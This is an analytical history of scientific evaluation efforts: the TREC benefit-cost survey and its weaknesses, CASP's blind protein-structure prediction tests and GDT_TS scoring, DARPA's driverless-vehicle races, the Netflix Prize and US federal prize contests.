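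In a survey plan filed with OMB, NIST proposed to find respondents through TREC's mailing list, which had about 500 members, and the newsletter of the field's main professional society, which went to about 1,700. NIST aimed for a response rate of about 5 percent, and respondents could win a $400 music player in a draw. Of the 404 people who responded, 93 worked for American organisations, 153 worked for foreign ones, and 158 did not give an employer or location. The benefit estimate uses only the responses from people at American organisations, and only 74 of them put a dollar value on their past use of TREC.

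The survey asked respondents to imagine that a manager or accountant wanted them to justify using TREC. It then offered a figure and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much value to their organisation's research. A "yes" led to a higher figure and a "no" to a lower one, until the answer changed. The formula for each figure was:

Y = (M + N × V × P) × X

M is a yearly membership fee for an organisation that supplies language data. N is the number of search researchers the respondent could speak for, and V is the yearly cost of employing one, about $146,000 including overheads. P is a percentage that started at 50 and could rise to 1,000 or fall to zero. X is the number of years the respondent's organisation had used TREC.

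For a company with ten researchers, ten years of use and a $20,000 fee, the opening figure would be about $7.5 million. The next figure would be $10.4 million if the respondent said yes and $3.9 million if the respondent said no. A respondent with no clear idea of the answer could easily settle near the first figure. Economists call this starting-point bias, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledged they could not control for it. They chose the bidding format because they expected too few respondents for the usual alternative, which shows each person a single price and infers the values statistically. Their description of the method also lists membership fees ten times higher than those in the questionnaire, which would raise this company's opening figure to $9.3 million.

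The wording also encouraged high valuations. A note told respondents to consider "what you should have paid, looking back", rather than what their organisation would or could have paid. Contingent valuation normally asks what people would be willing to pay, because a limited budget makes them weigh the purchase against other uses of the money. This survey didn't require that trade-off.

### From the answers to a ratio

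The respondents' valuations totalled $105.1 million in 2009 prices, including $90.2 million from companies. Where several people from one organisation answered, Rowe and colleagues used the figure from the most senior or best-informed person, or averaged the figures.

Rowe and colleagues also estimated the benefits to organisations that had not answered the survey. The companies that responded accounted for 58 percent of research spending among the companies on the study's list, and the universities for 47 percent of the academic total. NIST had aimed for 80 percent. Rowe and colleagues assumed that the rest had gained as much per research dollar as the respondents, which raised total benefits to $153.0 million. This is doubtful because the survey reached people largely through TREC's own channels and ended immediately for anyone who had never used its products, so organisations that did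 not respond may not have used TREC either.

The programme cost $29.0 million. NIST paid $11.2 million, DARPA $5.9 million, other government bodies (including intelligence agencies) $10.1 million, and organisations outside government $1.9 million. American participants spent another $1.0 million on travel and registration. The text gives the cost as $41.7 million at one point, probably by mistake, since the yearly figures add up to $29.0 million. A working paper by Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) also gives about $29 million.

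Rowe and colleagues discounted everything to 1991 at OMB's 7 percent. Recalculating from the yearly figures gives the same totals as theirs:

| | Respondents only | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted benefits | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Discounted costs | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Net present value | $37.4 million | $64.7 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 3.35 | 5.07 |

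The discount rate hardly affects the ratios, because TREC's costs and benefits were both spread over nearly two decades. Without discounting, the ratios would be 3.50 and 5.10. The internal rates of return, 128 and 250 percent, are less informative because they mainly reflect a small outlay in 1991 and the benefits respondents reported for the next few years.

### How much error the ratio can absorb

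The people who estimated TREC's value had benefited from it, and they read in the questionnaire that the most important reason to take part was to help TREC plan its future. Anyone who wanted the programme to continue had a reason to give a high estimate. Respondents faced no penalty for exaggerating, but they also gained nothing directly from it, and RTI promised to keep individual answers from NIST.

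The way companies reached their figures is a deeper problem. In follow-up interviews, they mostly said that they had added up what it would have cost to achieve the same quality on the same schedule without TREC. This resembles the counterfactual method of Link and Scott, and Albert Link worked with Rowe on the study. But the earlier interviews had suggested that many companies would have done something else instead. If so, they would never have spent the money they reported saving, and TREC's value to them was only the difference between the research they did and their next best option. Each company may also have counted the full cost of building its own large collection, when several might have shared one. University researchers generally estimated the time they would have wasted on poor data and failed methods. Their estimates are easier to believe because they had no extra money to spend.

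Respondents also said what their organisations would pay another supplier for the same services over the next year, which is closer to a real purchase than the retrospective question. Their answers implied a benefit of about $5.2 million, compared with $6.4 million for 2009 from the retrospective question, so the backward-looking wording may have inflated the values only moderately. This is weak evidence because the same people answered both questions and both used a bidding game.

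The total also depends on very few answers. Thirteen respondents at American search and software companies gave valuations from $0.1 million to $27.6 million, with a mean of $6.5 million. These add up to about $85 million, roughly four-fifths of all the benefits respondents reported, though some may have been duplicates from the same company. One person's $27.6 million estimate would make up about a quarter of all reported benefits.

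The study's cost estimate may be too low. Rowe and colleagues left out the time researchers spent preparing entries, reasoning that they would have been doing research anyway and that some had probably subtracted this time from their valuations. Under OMB's rules, however, participants' time is a cost. The travel figures imply roughly 550 American entries over the period. If each took one researcher three months, at the study's own labour rate, costs would rise by about $20 million before discounting.

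The lack of a control group is harder to correct. No comparable field had the same computers and the same commercial interest in search but no TREC. The counterfactual also assumes that nobody would have created a substitute during those 18 years, even as search became hugely valuable. If another agency had started an equally good and equally costly programme in 1998, TREC would deserve credit only for its results up to 1997.

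The table gives the effect of each change on its own. The calculation for the largest answer assumes that its benefits were spread over the years like those in the other answers.

| Assumption | Respondents only | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.35 | 5.07 |
| Programme cost was $41.7 million | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Largest single answer counts as zero | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Three months' work added per American entry | 2.1 | 3.1 |
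| Equivalent programme starts in 1998 | 2.3 | 4.4 |

All the ratios stay above 2. Counting the largest answer as zero and adding participants' work reduces the lower ratio to about 1.5. The 1998 case would have a much bigger effect on the net present value, cutting it from $37.4 million to about $7.7 million. TREC would still have been worth its cost, but would have been much less important. For the published programme to only break even, respondents would have had to overstate its value by a factor of 3.35. The survey's design makes that possible, but it would take a large error across the companies with the biggest valuations.

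Other omissions make the estimate too low. The lower ratio includes no benefit to organisations that did not respond. Neither ratio includes foreign users, although 132 foreign respondents valued TREC at an average of $290,000 each. The study ends in 2009, although researchers could keep using the existing collections after that. It leaves out separate benefits to students, although 84 percent of American academic respondents thought taking part in TREC had improved their graduate students' job prospects. By far the largest omission is the benefit to people who use search engines.

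### Up to 3.15 billion hours

The survey asked researchers to imagine searching the 1999 web on a 1999 computer, but with a 2009 search engine. On average, they estimated that people would find what they needed 215 percent faster than with a 1999 engine, and they credited TREC with 32 percent of the improvement.

Americans spent about 8.6 billion hours using search sites from 1999 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues multiplied this by 2.15 to estimate how long the same searches would have taken if search engines had not improved, and got 18.6 billion hours. They attributed "up to 3.15 billion" of the 9.9 billion hours saved to TREC. They did not convert the hours into dollars or include them in the ratios, explaining that the percentages used for search improvement and TREC's share were highly subjective and that people with worse search engines might have searched less.

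The calculation also applies the whole improvement of 2009 to every year, including 1999, when by definition there had been none. If the improvement had arrived evenly over the decade, TREC's share would be about 2.2 billion hours. The calculation may also understate TREC's share, because it treats "215 percent faster" as 2.15 times as fast, when the phrase normally means 3.15 times. It is unclear which figure respondents had in mind.

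The 32 percent is the least reliable number. Most respondents were information retrieval researchers who used TREC and had no way to observe how much it had contributed to commercial search engines. Varian told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, a period covering most of the decade in question, because its collections had not kept up with the amount of data search companies used. In his own history, Varian attributes a large improvement to PageRank, Google's method of ranking a page by the number and quality of the links to it, and later improvements to records of what users searched for and clicked on.

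TREC's tests did not always detect what would matter commercially. In 1999 one group tried PageRank on TREC's large web collection and, according to NIST's *Proceedings*, found no benefit on the standard measures. Researchers relying on that test alone could have dismissed a method that became very profitable in web search. One group's result does not prove much about PageRank, but a metric that rewards finding many relevant documents may undervalue a method that is good at finding the one page most people want, such as a company's home page.

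If the improvement arrived evenly, TREC deserved only 1 percent of the credit and an hour of a user's time was worth one dollar, the benefit would still be about $70 million, more than twice the programme's undiscounted cost. The benefit to users could therefore easily exceed all the benefits counted in the published ratios. Its size depends almost entirely on how much of the improvement would have happened without TREC, which the survey could not establish.

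### A study for the agency that ran the programme

NIST paid for the study of its own programme, and the official recipient was its economist Gregory Tassey, whose guide to such studies is mentioned earlier. According to an archived NIST page, one purpose of the agency's impact studies is to inform "policy and budget communities" about the returns on its work. NIST later quoted the $3.35 to $5.07 range in a slide presentation on challenge problems, along with IBM's statement that taking part in TREC had helped improve its products.

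NIST also chose which programmes to study by their perceived effect on industry, not at random, according to its summary of 16 studies from 2000 to 2011. The summary reports an average benefit-cost ratio of 47 to 1. The selection makes this average a poor guide to NIST's research as a whole, but does not by itself bias the estimate for TREC, which was far below the average. The TREC study also seems restrained in some respects. Rowe and colleagues published the questionnaire, the yearly figures and the range of company answers, which let others find the weaknesses described here. They could have reported a ratio above 70, even after discounting, if they had valued the 3.15 billion hours at one dollar each.

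No independent study seems to have tested their result. The working paper by Link and colleagues concerns the same programme, and all three of its authors had worked on the original study. So there has been no new estimate since 2010 of whether TREC still repays its cost. Rowe and colleagues expected a net benefit of $3.5 million to $5.4 million in the following year, but warned that past returns did not guarantee similar ones later. Reported benefits had already peaked between 1998 and 2001, and many of the experts they interviewed thought TREC would remain worth the money only if it kept moving to problems that lacked data and evaluation methods.

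## 1994–2016: CASP and blind tests of protein structure prediction

TREC's organisers had to hire people to decide which documents answered a query. Protein structure prediction has a firmer answer key, because laboratories can measure the structures that teams try to predict. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue, that folds into a particular three-dimensional structure. This structure determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but measuring the structure is much harder. The classic method, growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, can take years for a single structure. Because the order of the amino acids determines the structure, it should be possible to calculate the structure from the order, and researchers had been trying since about 1970.

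By the early 1990s, many researchers thought they were close to solving protein structure prediction. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recall the excitement over simplified physical models of the protein chain and over threading, which fits a new sequence onto each known structure in a library to find the best match. These methods then disappointed people who tried to apply them. Lupas and colleagues suspect that some of the reported successes were "postdiction", meaning the researchers already knew the structures they were predicting. An honest researcher can also tune a program to a known answer, so this doesn't require fraud.

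Users of the programs had also begun to worry about "over optimistic claims", according to Gu and Bourne in *CASP and Other Community-Wide Assessments to Advance the Field of Structure Prediction*. CASP's organisers were harsher in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, where Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) wrote that peer review was not always working as it should and that misleading claims were published much more often than in most other disciplines. They gave no count, and CASP's founders had some reason to remember the years before it as bad, but the results of the first test supported them.

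John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, ran that test in 1994 with three colleagues. *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, 1995) describes how they asked laboratories for structures that were nearly finished or still unpublished. They obtained 33 proteins, but some laboratories did not finish in time and others published too early, so teams made predictions for only 24. Thirty-five teams took part, and the organisers thought them courageous for risking their reputations in public. Four researchers whom the organisers considered key to the hardest category submitted nothing, and two refused outright. The test became CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since.

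### From sequence to meeting

By the seventh round, in 2006, the process had settled down. Laboratories first told the organisers which structures they were about to publish. In the early rounds, the organisers had canvassed research groups around the world, most of which could offer only one protein. By 2006 nearly all the proteins came from structural genomics centres, large projects that determined structures in bulk. The biggest contributors agreed that the public archive, the Protein Data Bank, would hold their structures for three weeks before releasing them. When the teams received the sequences, the laboratories had already solved the structures, but the teams could not look them up.

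The organisers released 104 sequences between May and August. Teams of people usually had three weeks to submit a model, which is a list of coordinates for the protein's atoms. Automatic programs, called servers, had 48 hours. A team could submit up to five models of each protein but had to say which it thought was best. The assessors concentrated on that one, which kept teams from submitting a range of guesses and taking credit for the luckiest.

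The organisers set the short deadlines because information about several structures had leaked in the previous round. Even so, they had to cancel four proteins because details came out early, and a protein is useless as a blind test once anybody publishes its structure. The assessors rejected three more because the experimental structures were poor, and two structures never arrived, which left 95 proteins. The tests also depend on other researchers to offer structures. When the American structural genomics centres closed, the 2016 round faced what its organisers called a potential crisis, until 34 research groups offered structures of their own.

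After the deadline, the organisers calculated scores and passed them to independent assessors, with a separate team for each main category. The assessors learned who had submitted each model only after presenting their conclusions to one another and to the organisers. They then invited some of the more successful prediction teams to speak at a meeting.

The 1994 meeting was mainly about failure. Moult, Pedersen and colleagues thought the experiment's main value lay in the many things that went wrong, and they told speakers to explain their mistakes in the published papers. Participants later became less interested in hearing about failures. In 2004 the organisers set aside a day of the meeting for promising methods, but it was not a success. One participant objected to hearing "talks about things that don't work", and the organisers did not repeat the session in 2006.

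### Scoring a shape

CASP's main score since 1998 has been GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the model over the measured structure and adjusts the fit. It then looks at one carbon atom in each residue, on the main chain, and finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms of this kind are about 3.8 Å apart. The score is the average of the four percentages:

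GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a model has 40 percent of its residues within 1 Å, 60 percent within 2 Å, 80 percent within 4 Å and 95 percent within 8 Å, its score is the average of those percentages, 68.75. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide in which a score of about 20 means the model is largely random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and 70 means the model is accurate both overall and locally. A model that scores above 95 is as good as one built from experimental data.

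The obvious alternative to GDT_TS is root-mean-square deviation, which squares each residue's error, averages the squares and takes the square root. A few large errors can dominate the result. Suppose one model of a 100-residue protein has 90 residues 0.9 Å from their true positions and a loose end of ten residues 30 Å away, while another has every residue 9 Å off. The root-mean-square deviation is 9.5 Å for the first and 9.0 Å for the second, so the useless model appears slightly better, whereas GDT_TS scores the first 90 and the second 0.

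Averaging also loses information. These two models have the same score:

| | Within 1 Å | Within 2 Å | Within 4 Å | Within 8 Å | GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 68.75 |
| Model B | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 68.75 |

Model A is more precise in places but badly wrong about one residue in twenty. That may not matter to a biologist if those residues form a floppy tail, but if they form the pocket where a drug binds, Model B could be much more useful. GDT_TS also doesn't measure the side chains, the groups of atoms that branch off the main chain and are responsible for much of the protein's chemistry. In 2006 the organisers added a stricter version, with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, to detect small improvements in already good models. For the hardest proteins, the assessors used GDT_TS only to make a shortlist, and ranked the models by eye.

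A reliable ranking also needs enough proteins. In *Reliability of Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction Methods*, Marti-Renom, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2002) used the 2000 round as an example to examine how many proteins, or how large a lead, such a ranking would require. Suppose the gap between two methods varies from protein to protein with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 20 proteins, the average gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. Over 100 proteins, the standard error falls to 1 point, and the same lead would be convincing. The 2006 round was the first to reach the organisers' long-held goal of 100 proteins, but relatively few were in the hardest class, so small improvements there remained hard to detect.

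### Rules against particular failures

The current rules, set out in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17*, bar assessors from competing in the parts of the experiment they assess. This stops them from marking their own work or choosing a measure that favors their own method, which is a risk because CASP encourages assessors to invent new measures. In 2006 one assessor, Randy Read, tested whether models were good enough for molecular replacement, in which crystallographers use an approximate model to interpret X-ray data. His test was closer to practical use than any average of distances. But changing measures makes rounds harder to compare. *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* used a different ranking score from the previous round, so its results could not be compared directly with that round's.

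Teams must also submit an abstract describing their method. A team that doesn't submit one gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the meeting. Without this rule, a team could win and keep its method secret, and its rivals would learn only that somebody had done better. In 1994 the organisers did not know at first what to ask about methods, and they never filled all the resulting gaps. However, an abstract need not be detailed enough for a rival to rebuild the method, and in 2007 the organisers conceded that even the published papers often left details out.

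CASP groups proteins by difficulty so that a change in the mix of proteins isn't mistaken for progress. The easiest proteins have a close relative whose known structure teams can use as a template. The hardest have no usable template. If methods score 80 on easy proteins and 30 on hard ones, a round with equal numbers of each will average 55. Making three-quarters of the proteins easy would raise the average to 67.5 without any improvement in the methods.

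The classes do not solve the problem completely. CASP often splits a large protein into parts and scores each part separately. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* explains that two parts are sometimes kept together because some team has worked out how they fit. As teams get better at this, the parts become larger and harder to predict, which can hide some of the improvement.

The organisers also change the categories, so that teams do not spend all their effort on one kind of accuracy. Since 2006 they have assessed how well programs estimate the errors in models. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, explain that a more accurate method is only of academic interest if its accuracy varies and users can't tell which models to trust. In 2008 the organisers added a category for refinement, or improving an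 existing model. In 2016 they added one for complexes of several chains and dropped the prediction of disordered regions, which have no fixed shape.

CASP gives no cash prizes, although the Protein Structure Prediction Center, announcing the 1996 round, expected "some financial assistance" to be available for the more successful teams. A large prize would give competitors a reason to look for leaks of the unpublished structures that laboratories share with CASP on trust. The organisers would also have to pick a winner when the scores often could not separate the leading teams. In 1995 they asked readers not to use the results to condemn or exalt any group. Even without prize money, though, scientists value an invitation to speak and a published paper, and Moult and colleagues (2007) acknowledged that CASP focused attention on results at the expense of methods.

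### Early gains and a long plateau

In 1994, predictions for proteins without templates were essentially random. Even with a template, teams struggled to produce a model closer to the true structure than the template was. The *New York Times* headline on the 1996 round was "Proteins 1, Computer 0", but predictions had improved somewhat since 1994, particularly for the hardest proteins.

From 1998 to 2002, the main gains came from better ways of finding templates. New search programs could detect that two proteins were related even when their sequences had almost no recognisable similarity, and related proteins usually keep much the same fold. This helped most with proteins of intermediate difficulty. For proteins without templates, teams began to use fragment assembly, which builds a model by searching for short pieces of known structures that fit together well. According to the Protein Structure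 Prediction Center, which runs CASP's data and website, probably the first reasonably accurate model of a protein without a template came in the 2000 round. Fragment assembly worked for small proteins but did not scale to larger ones.

*Progress over the first decade of CASP experiments* (Kryshtafovych, Venclovas and colleagues, 2005) found impressive total improvement for proteins with distant templates, though the most recent gain was modest, and hardly any detectable progress for proteins with very close templates. By 2006 the typical GDT_TS score for template-based models of medium difficulty had roughly doubled since 1994. Servers had also nearly caught up with human teams, which made good models available to biologists with no expertise in prediction. The comparison was hard on the servers, because human teams could see the servers' models before submitting their own and usually started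 from them.

Progress then slowed for about a decade. The organisers reported in 2007 that the new methods for proteins without templates seemed to have "run out of steam". Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, write that overall progress largely stalled between the 2002 and 2016 rounds. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center, template-based models improved more from 2014 to 2016 than in the ten years before. CASP's public funder, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), gives a more positive account in *More Than 25 Years of Competition and Collaboration Advance the Prediction of Protein Shapes* (2021), in which average accuracy rises with every round. Both could be true if the increases were very small, but a reader of the NIGMS account would not guess there had been a plateau.

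The length and depth of the plateau are uncertain because every round uses new proteins. Harder proteins could have hidden some improvement in the methods, but the archives of known sequences and structures grew throughout, which made prediction easier even without better methods. *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker Basic Medical Research Award* puts the plateau at 2014 after correcting for the larger database. CASP's difficulty scale corrects for how similar the best template is, but not for how many other related proteins are available.

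### Contacts from evolution

The plateau for the hardest proteins ended when CASP entrants succeeded with an older idea. Two residues that are far apart along the chain can touch once the protein folds. If a mutation changes one of them, a matching change in the other may keep the protein working. Researchers can look for such pairs in an alignment, a table of related proteins' sequences with corresponding residues in the same column. When the entries in two columns tend to change together, the residues may be in contact. Enough correct contacts rule out most of the shapes the chain could take.

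For years the predictions were poor. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching, and programs that examined one pair at a time could not separate these indirect links from direct ones. From about 2010, researchers used direct coupling analysis, which analyzes all the pairs at once to find the set of direct links that best explains the whole pattern.

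At first, CASP could not show whether this approach worked. *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction in CASP10* found that groups using the newest methods had stayed out of the 2012 round, probably because the methods needed very large alignments, which did not exist for any of the 114 proteins. That year's scores therefore did not reflect the approach that would soon change the field.

In 2014 the new contact methods produced accurate models of two fairly large proteins without templates. One had 256 residues, well above the usual limit of about 120. By 2016 most groups had adopted these methods. For a protein with L residues, CASP measures precision as the share of a program's L/5 most confident contact predictions that are correct. It includes only contacts between residues at least 24 places apart, because close neighbours in the chain are often in contact anyway. The best group's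 precision rose from 27 percent in 2014 to 47 percent in 2016, which for a 150-residue protein means about 14 correct contacts out of 30 instead of 8. Twenty-six methods in 2016 did better than the best method of 2014.

The models improved too. Of the 32 proteins without templates that had more than 100 residues, half had a model scoring above 50, which teams had almost never achieved before at that length. The largest alignment in the round had 5,095 sequences, and the most confident contact predictions for that protein were all correct. Its best model scored 80, while 20 servers averaged 39.

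Moult and colleagues (2018) called this the clearest case in CASP's history of a theoretical advance improving the models. Their results also show that it depended heavily on data, since models were much more likely to be accurate where alignments were large, and the alignments were growing because of genome sequencing projects unrelated to CASP. The organisers attribute that year's improvement in template-based models to several smaller advances, including better alignment with the template and the use of more than one template. Contact prediction does not seem to have directly caused that improvement.

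Even after these gains, predicted structures were seldom as accurate as those from X-rays, but they were still useful for some purposes. A model from the 2014 round scored only 62.8, yet CASP models of that protein helped crystallographers solve its structure. By 2018, the modelling server Swiss-Model was handling about one request a minute.

### Did CASP kill bad methods?

In an interview with Chen in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, Moult said that CASP had clearly shown some "enthusiasms" to be "duds" that researchers would otherwise have pursued for years. Moult gave no examples there, and the published record does not contain a clear-cut one.

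Energy minimisation moves the atoms of a model towards positions with lower calculated energy, on the theory that a natural structure has low energy. In 1994, CASP showed that this popular technique was failing, as it only seemed to make errors worse. Researchers kept working on physics-based methods, and by 2016 three of the four best refinement methods used molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move under physical forces. The physics-based approach improved partly because CASP had created a category to encourage work on refinement.

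CASP's scores may also have moved researchers away from threading, which accounted for 66 of the 129 structure predictions in 1994. A few rounds later, the statistical search for related proteins had become the main tool. But researchers might have switched without the scores, because the search programs were better and easy to try.

Contact prediction shows the risk of abandoning a method too early. In 2006 the organisers saw "little sign of progress" in the category but kept it because some participants were convinced that it would matter in the long run. The approach later produced the field's largest improvement in a decade, but researchers might have abandoned it if they had all treated ten years of low scores as final. A score measures how well a method works on the data available at the time, and researchers still have to judge whether the method could improve.

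### Good measurement during a standstill

The plateau is evidence that a good test is not enough to produce progress. CASP had blind predictions, independent assessors and a stable main score throughout those years, and more than 200 groups were taking part by 2002. The groups knew where their methods failed, but they still needed new ideas and much larger sequence databases.

The results were also a poor guide to which ideas would improve prediction. In 2007 the organisers thought further progress would clearly require bringing more physics back into modelling. They invited physicists to the meeting and found that the two groups still disagreed about the value of large-scale testing. Physics helped with refinement, but the improvement in the hardest class of targets came from statistical analysis of protein evolution.

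Measurement probably mattered more once a good idea existed. Most groups adopted the new contact methods within two years of their success on just two proteins in a blind test, where rivals could see that nobody had known the answers. The groups might have learned about them from journals anyway, since direct coupling analysis was published before it succeeded at CASP. In 2007 the organisers acknowledged that it was hard to know how much of the progress since 1994 "would have occurred anyway".

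## 2004–2026: Government cash prizes and the evidence on contests

CASP attracted more than 200 groups without cash prizes. DARPA offered cash, hoping to reach inventors who had never worked on a military problem. Since 1999, Congress had allowed the agency to award up to $10 million a year in prizes. DARPA first used this power for driverless ground vehicles, because Congress also wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015.

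### Three races

Before the 2004 contest, laboratories had driverless vehicles, but many moved slowly. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains that researchers were focused on fundamental understanding, often with heavy computation, and expected faster computers to make the vehicles faster later. DARPA wanted an average of 15 to 20 miles per hour over rough ground. It promised $1 million to the team whose vehicle completed a desert course fastest, in under ten hours and without human control. Teams could not use federal money, or any federal equipment that DARPA did not offer to everyone.

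| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of streets with traffic |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 13 | 23 | 11 |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Prize money offered | $1 million | $2 million | $3.5 million |

In 2004 the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, got stuck after 7.4 miles. Another flipped at its first right-angle turn, and four never left the start area. DARPA did not award the prize, and then doubled it.

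DARPA kept the route of the second race secret, much as other organisers do with a test set. It closed the area to teams ten weeks ahead and revealed the exact course two hours before the start, so nobody could tune a vehicle to it. Stanford's entry, a modified Volkswagen called Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. Four vehicles finished within the time limit. A fifth, a truck called TerraMax, also finished but needed about 13 hours of driving over two days. In a report to Congress, DARPA (2006) described the race as largely a software contest, since every vehicle that started was mechanically capable of finishing.

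The 2007 race took place on a former air base in California, where DARPA required vehicles to merge, pass, park and cross junctions among other traffic. Speed alone could no longer decide the result, and Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 officials judged the vehicles using the California driver's handbook. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000.

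The vehicles clearly improved between 2004 and 2005, but it is harder to say how much the prize contributed. The 35 returning teams had another 19 months to work before the second race, and the other 160 applicants could read the technical papers from the first. In 2004, DARPA doubted that the field would have progressed much without the challenge or "substantial new investment". It never gave a similar sum in grants to a similar number of researchers, so there is no direct comparison between the prize and new investment.

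The later results are mixed too. The armed forces missed the 2015 goal, but R&D World traces today's driverless taxis partly to the races. Some of the most useful work came from teams that lost. Team DAD, a small Californian entrant, dropped out of the 2005 race after 26 miles, but it had built a rotating sensor with 64 lasers that scanned in every direction. The team founders' company, Velodyne, sold the sensor to other teams for the 2007 race.

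### What DARPA and the teams spent

DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 race in addition to the $2 million prize, so the winner received about a fifth of the total. The rest went on contractors, site visits, biological surveys, a radio network across 500 square miles of desert, and the lease of 30 pickup trucks to follow the vehicles. About 100 government employees also helped part time, and their salaries are not in DARPA's list of expenses.

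Much of the selection happened before the final. DARPA's staff visited 118 teams and ran each vehicle three times over a standard course of about 200 metres. The scores from these visits correlated well with the results in the desert. A cheaper contest could therefore have identified many of the best teams, but it could not have shown that a vehicle would complete 132 miles. It would also have attracted less publicity, which DARPA considered an essential part of the programme's impact.

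In 2007 DARPA also paid some teams to develop their cars before the competition. According to Lockheed Martin's *Philadelphia-Based Autonomous Car Finishes DARPA's International Urban Challenge Competition* (2007), 11 teams could each receive up to $1 million for reaching technical milestones, or up to $11 million in total, compared with $3.5 million in prizes. The other 78 teams got no development money from DARPA, but one of them, the Ben Franklin Racing Team, finished the course with Lockheed Martin's backing.

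The races brought in outsiders, but money still helped. Make's *Cars Without Drivers* (2008) describes groups of five or six tinkerers who had modified their own cars and were competing against universities and corporations with millions of dollars. The magazine thought all the cars performed admirably, but those from teams with more resources drove better.

The Register (2006) put the cost of the most successful teams' vehicles at well over $1 million each, with much of the equipment donated. The cash alone could not justify such spending. With equal chances of winning, the $2 million prize would have been worth about $47,000 to each of the 43 semi-finalists of 2005. Team Overbot reached the semi-final but not the race. Just five items in its *Initial budget estimates*, including two small off-road vehicles and their radar, add up to between $45,000 and $147,000.

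Labour probably cost more than parts. The semi-final teams had over 1,000 members in total. If each member gave only one month of work, valued at $100,000 a year, their time was worth about $8.3 million, more than DARPA spent on running the event. Many of them presumably enjoyed the work or learned from it, a benefit the estimate leaves out.

### Netflix pays for ten percent

In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, set a similar kind of target at its own expense, offering $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in its predictions of how customers would rate films. The contest drew submissions from 5,169 individuals and teams, according to the leaderboard figure cited in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011).

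Netflix scored entries by root-mean-square error, the same kind of average that CASP's organisers found too sensitive to a few large mistakes. Ratings ran from one to five stars, which limited how large a mistake could be. Netflix's own program had an error of 0.9525 stars on the test set, and the target was a 10% reduction, to about 0.857. A merger of several teams won in 2009 by combining many different models.

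Netflix adopted two methods from an early stage of the contest, but its engineers decided that the final system's additional accuracy did not justify the effort of deploying it. By then the company had also begun to stream films, which gave it new information about what people watched. The contest's metric did not include how hard a system would be to run, just as DARPA's speech tests had not counted processing time.

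The prize may still have been good value. For a modest sum, Netflix got useful methods and years of attention from specialists, and it did not have to build a physical test course. But it had tied the prize to a numerical target, and the last part of the improvement needed to reach it turned out to be worth little to the company. Netflix bore that loss itself, whereas taxpayers bear the loss when a government agency sets the wrong target. The agency may also have no product in which the mistake would show up.

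### About a hundred federal contests a year

By 2009 several American agencies had their own prize programmes. Stine (2009), in *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes*, judged that a Defense Department contest for a wearable power pack had been the most successful of the completed contests at reaching a specific target. The winner was the lightest system that supplied the required energy and weighed no more than 4 kilograms. The task suited a prize well because the organisers could determine the result with a scale and a meter.

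Congress extended prize authority to every federal agency in the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which President Obama signed in January 2011 (Bershteyn and VanRoekel, *Prize Authority in the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act*). The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2018) sets out the main terms. An agency must have all the money committed before it announces a contest. Entrants accept the risks and give up claims against the government, which cannot take an interest in their intellectual property without written consent. Only American citizens, permanent residents and companies based in the United States can win. The head of the agency must approve any award above $1 million, and Congress must receive 30 days' notice of a prize above $50 million.

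The law covers more than scored competitions. An agency can also hold a contest to collect ideas or encourage people to change their behaviour, with judges choosing the winners.

Federal agencies had 7 active contests under the act in the 2011 financial year and 63 in 2016. Over the same period, the total prize money on offer rose from $247,000 to more than $30 million. The average per contest rose from about $35,000 to $528,000, but the median prize rose only from $34,500 to $41,590, which would not pay one researcher for a year. A few large contests therefore account for most of the growth in prize money.

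Agencies ran more than 840 contests under all laws between 2010 and June 2018 and offered over $280 million. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counted another 607 on the government's contest website from 2020 to 2025. Both figures average roughly a hundred a year, so the practice seems to have levelled off.

Of the 607 contests, 178 concerned health, life science or biomedical research. CSET picked out 44 of these that involved AI or scientific data, with total prizes of $24.6 million. The National Institutes of Health ran 20 and offered $14.1 million. DARPA ran only two, but they offered $7.5 million, almost a third of the total. The Food and Drug Administration ran six without any prize money. One of these tested teams' methods for finding genetic variants in hard-to-map regions of the genome, using data from the agency's own platform.

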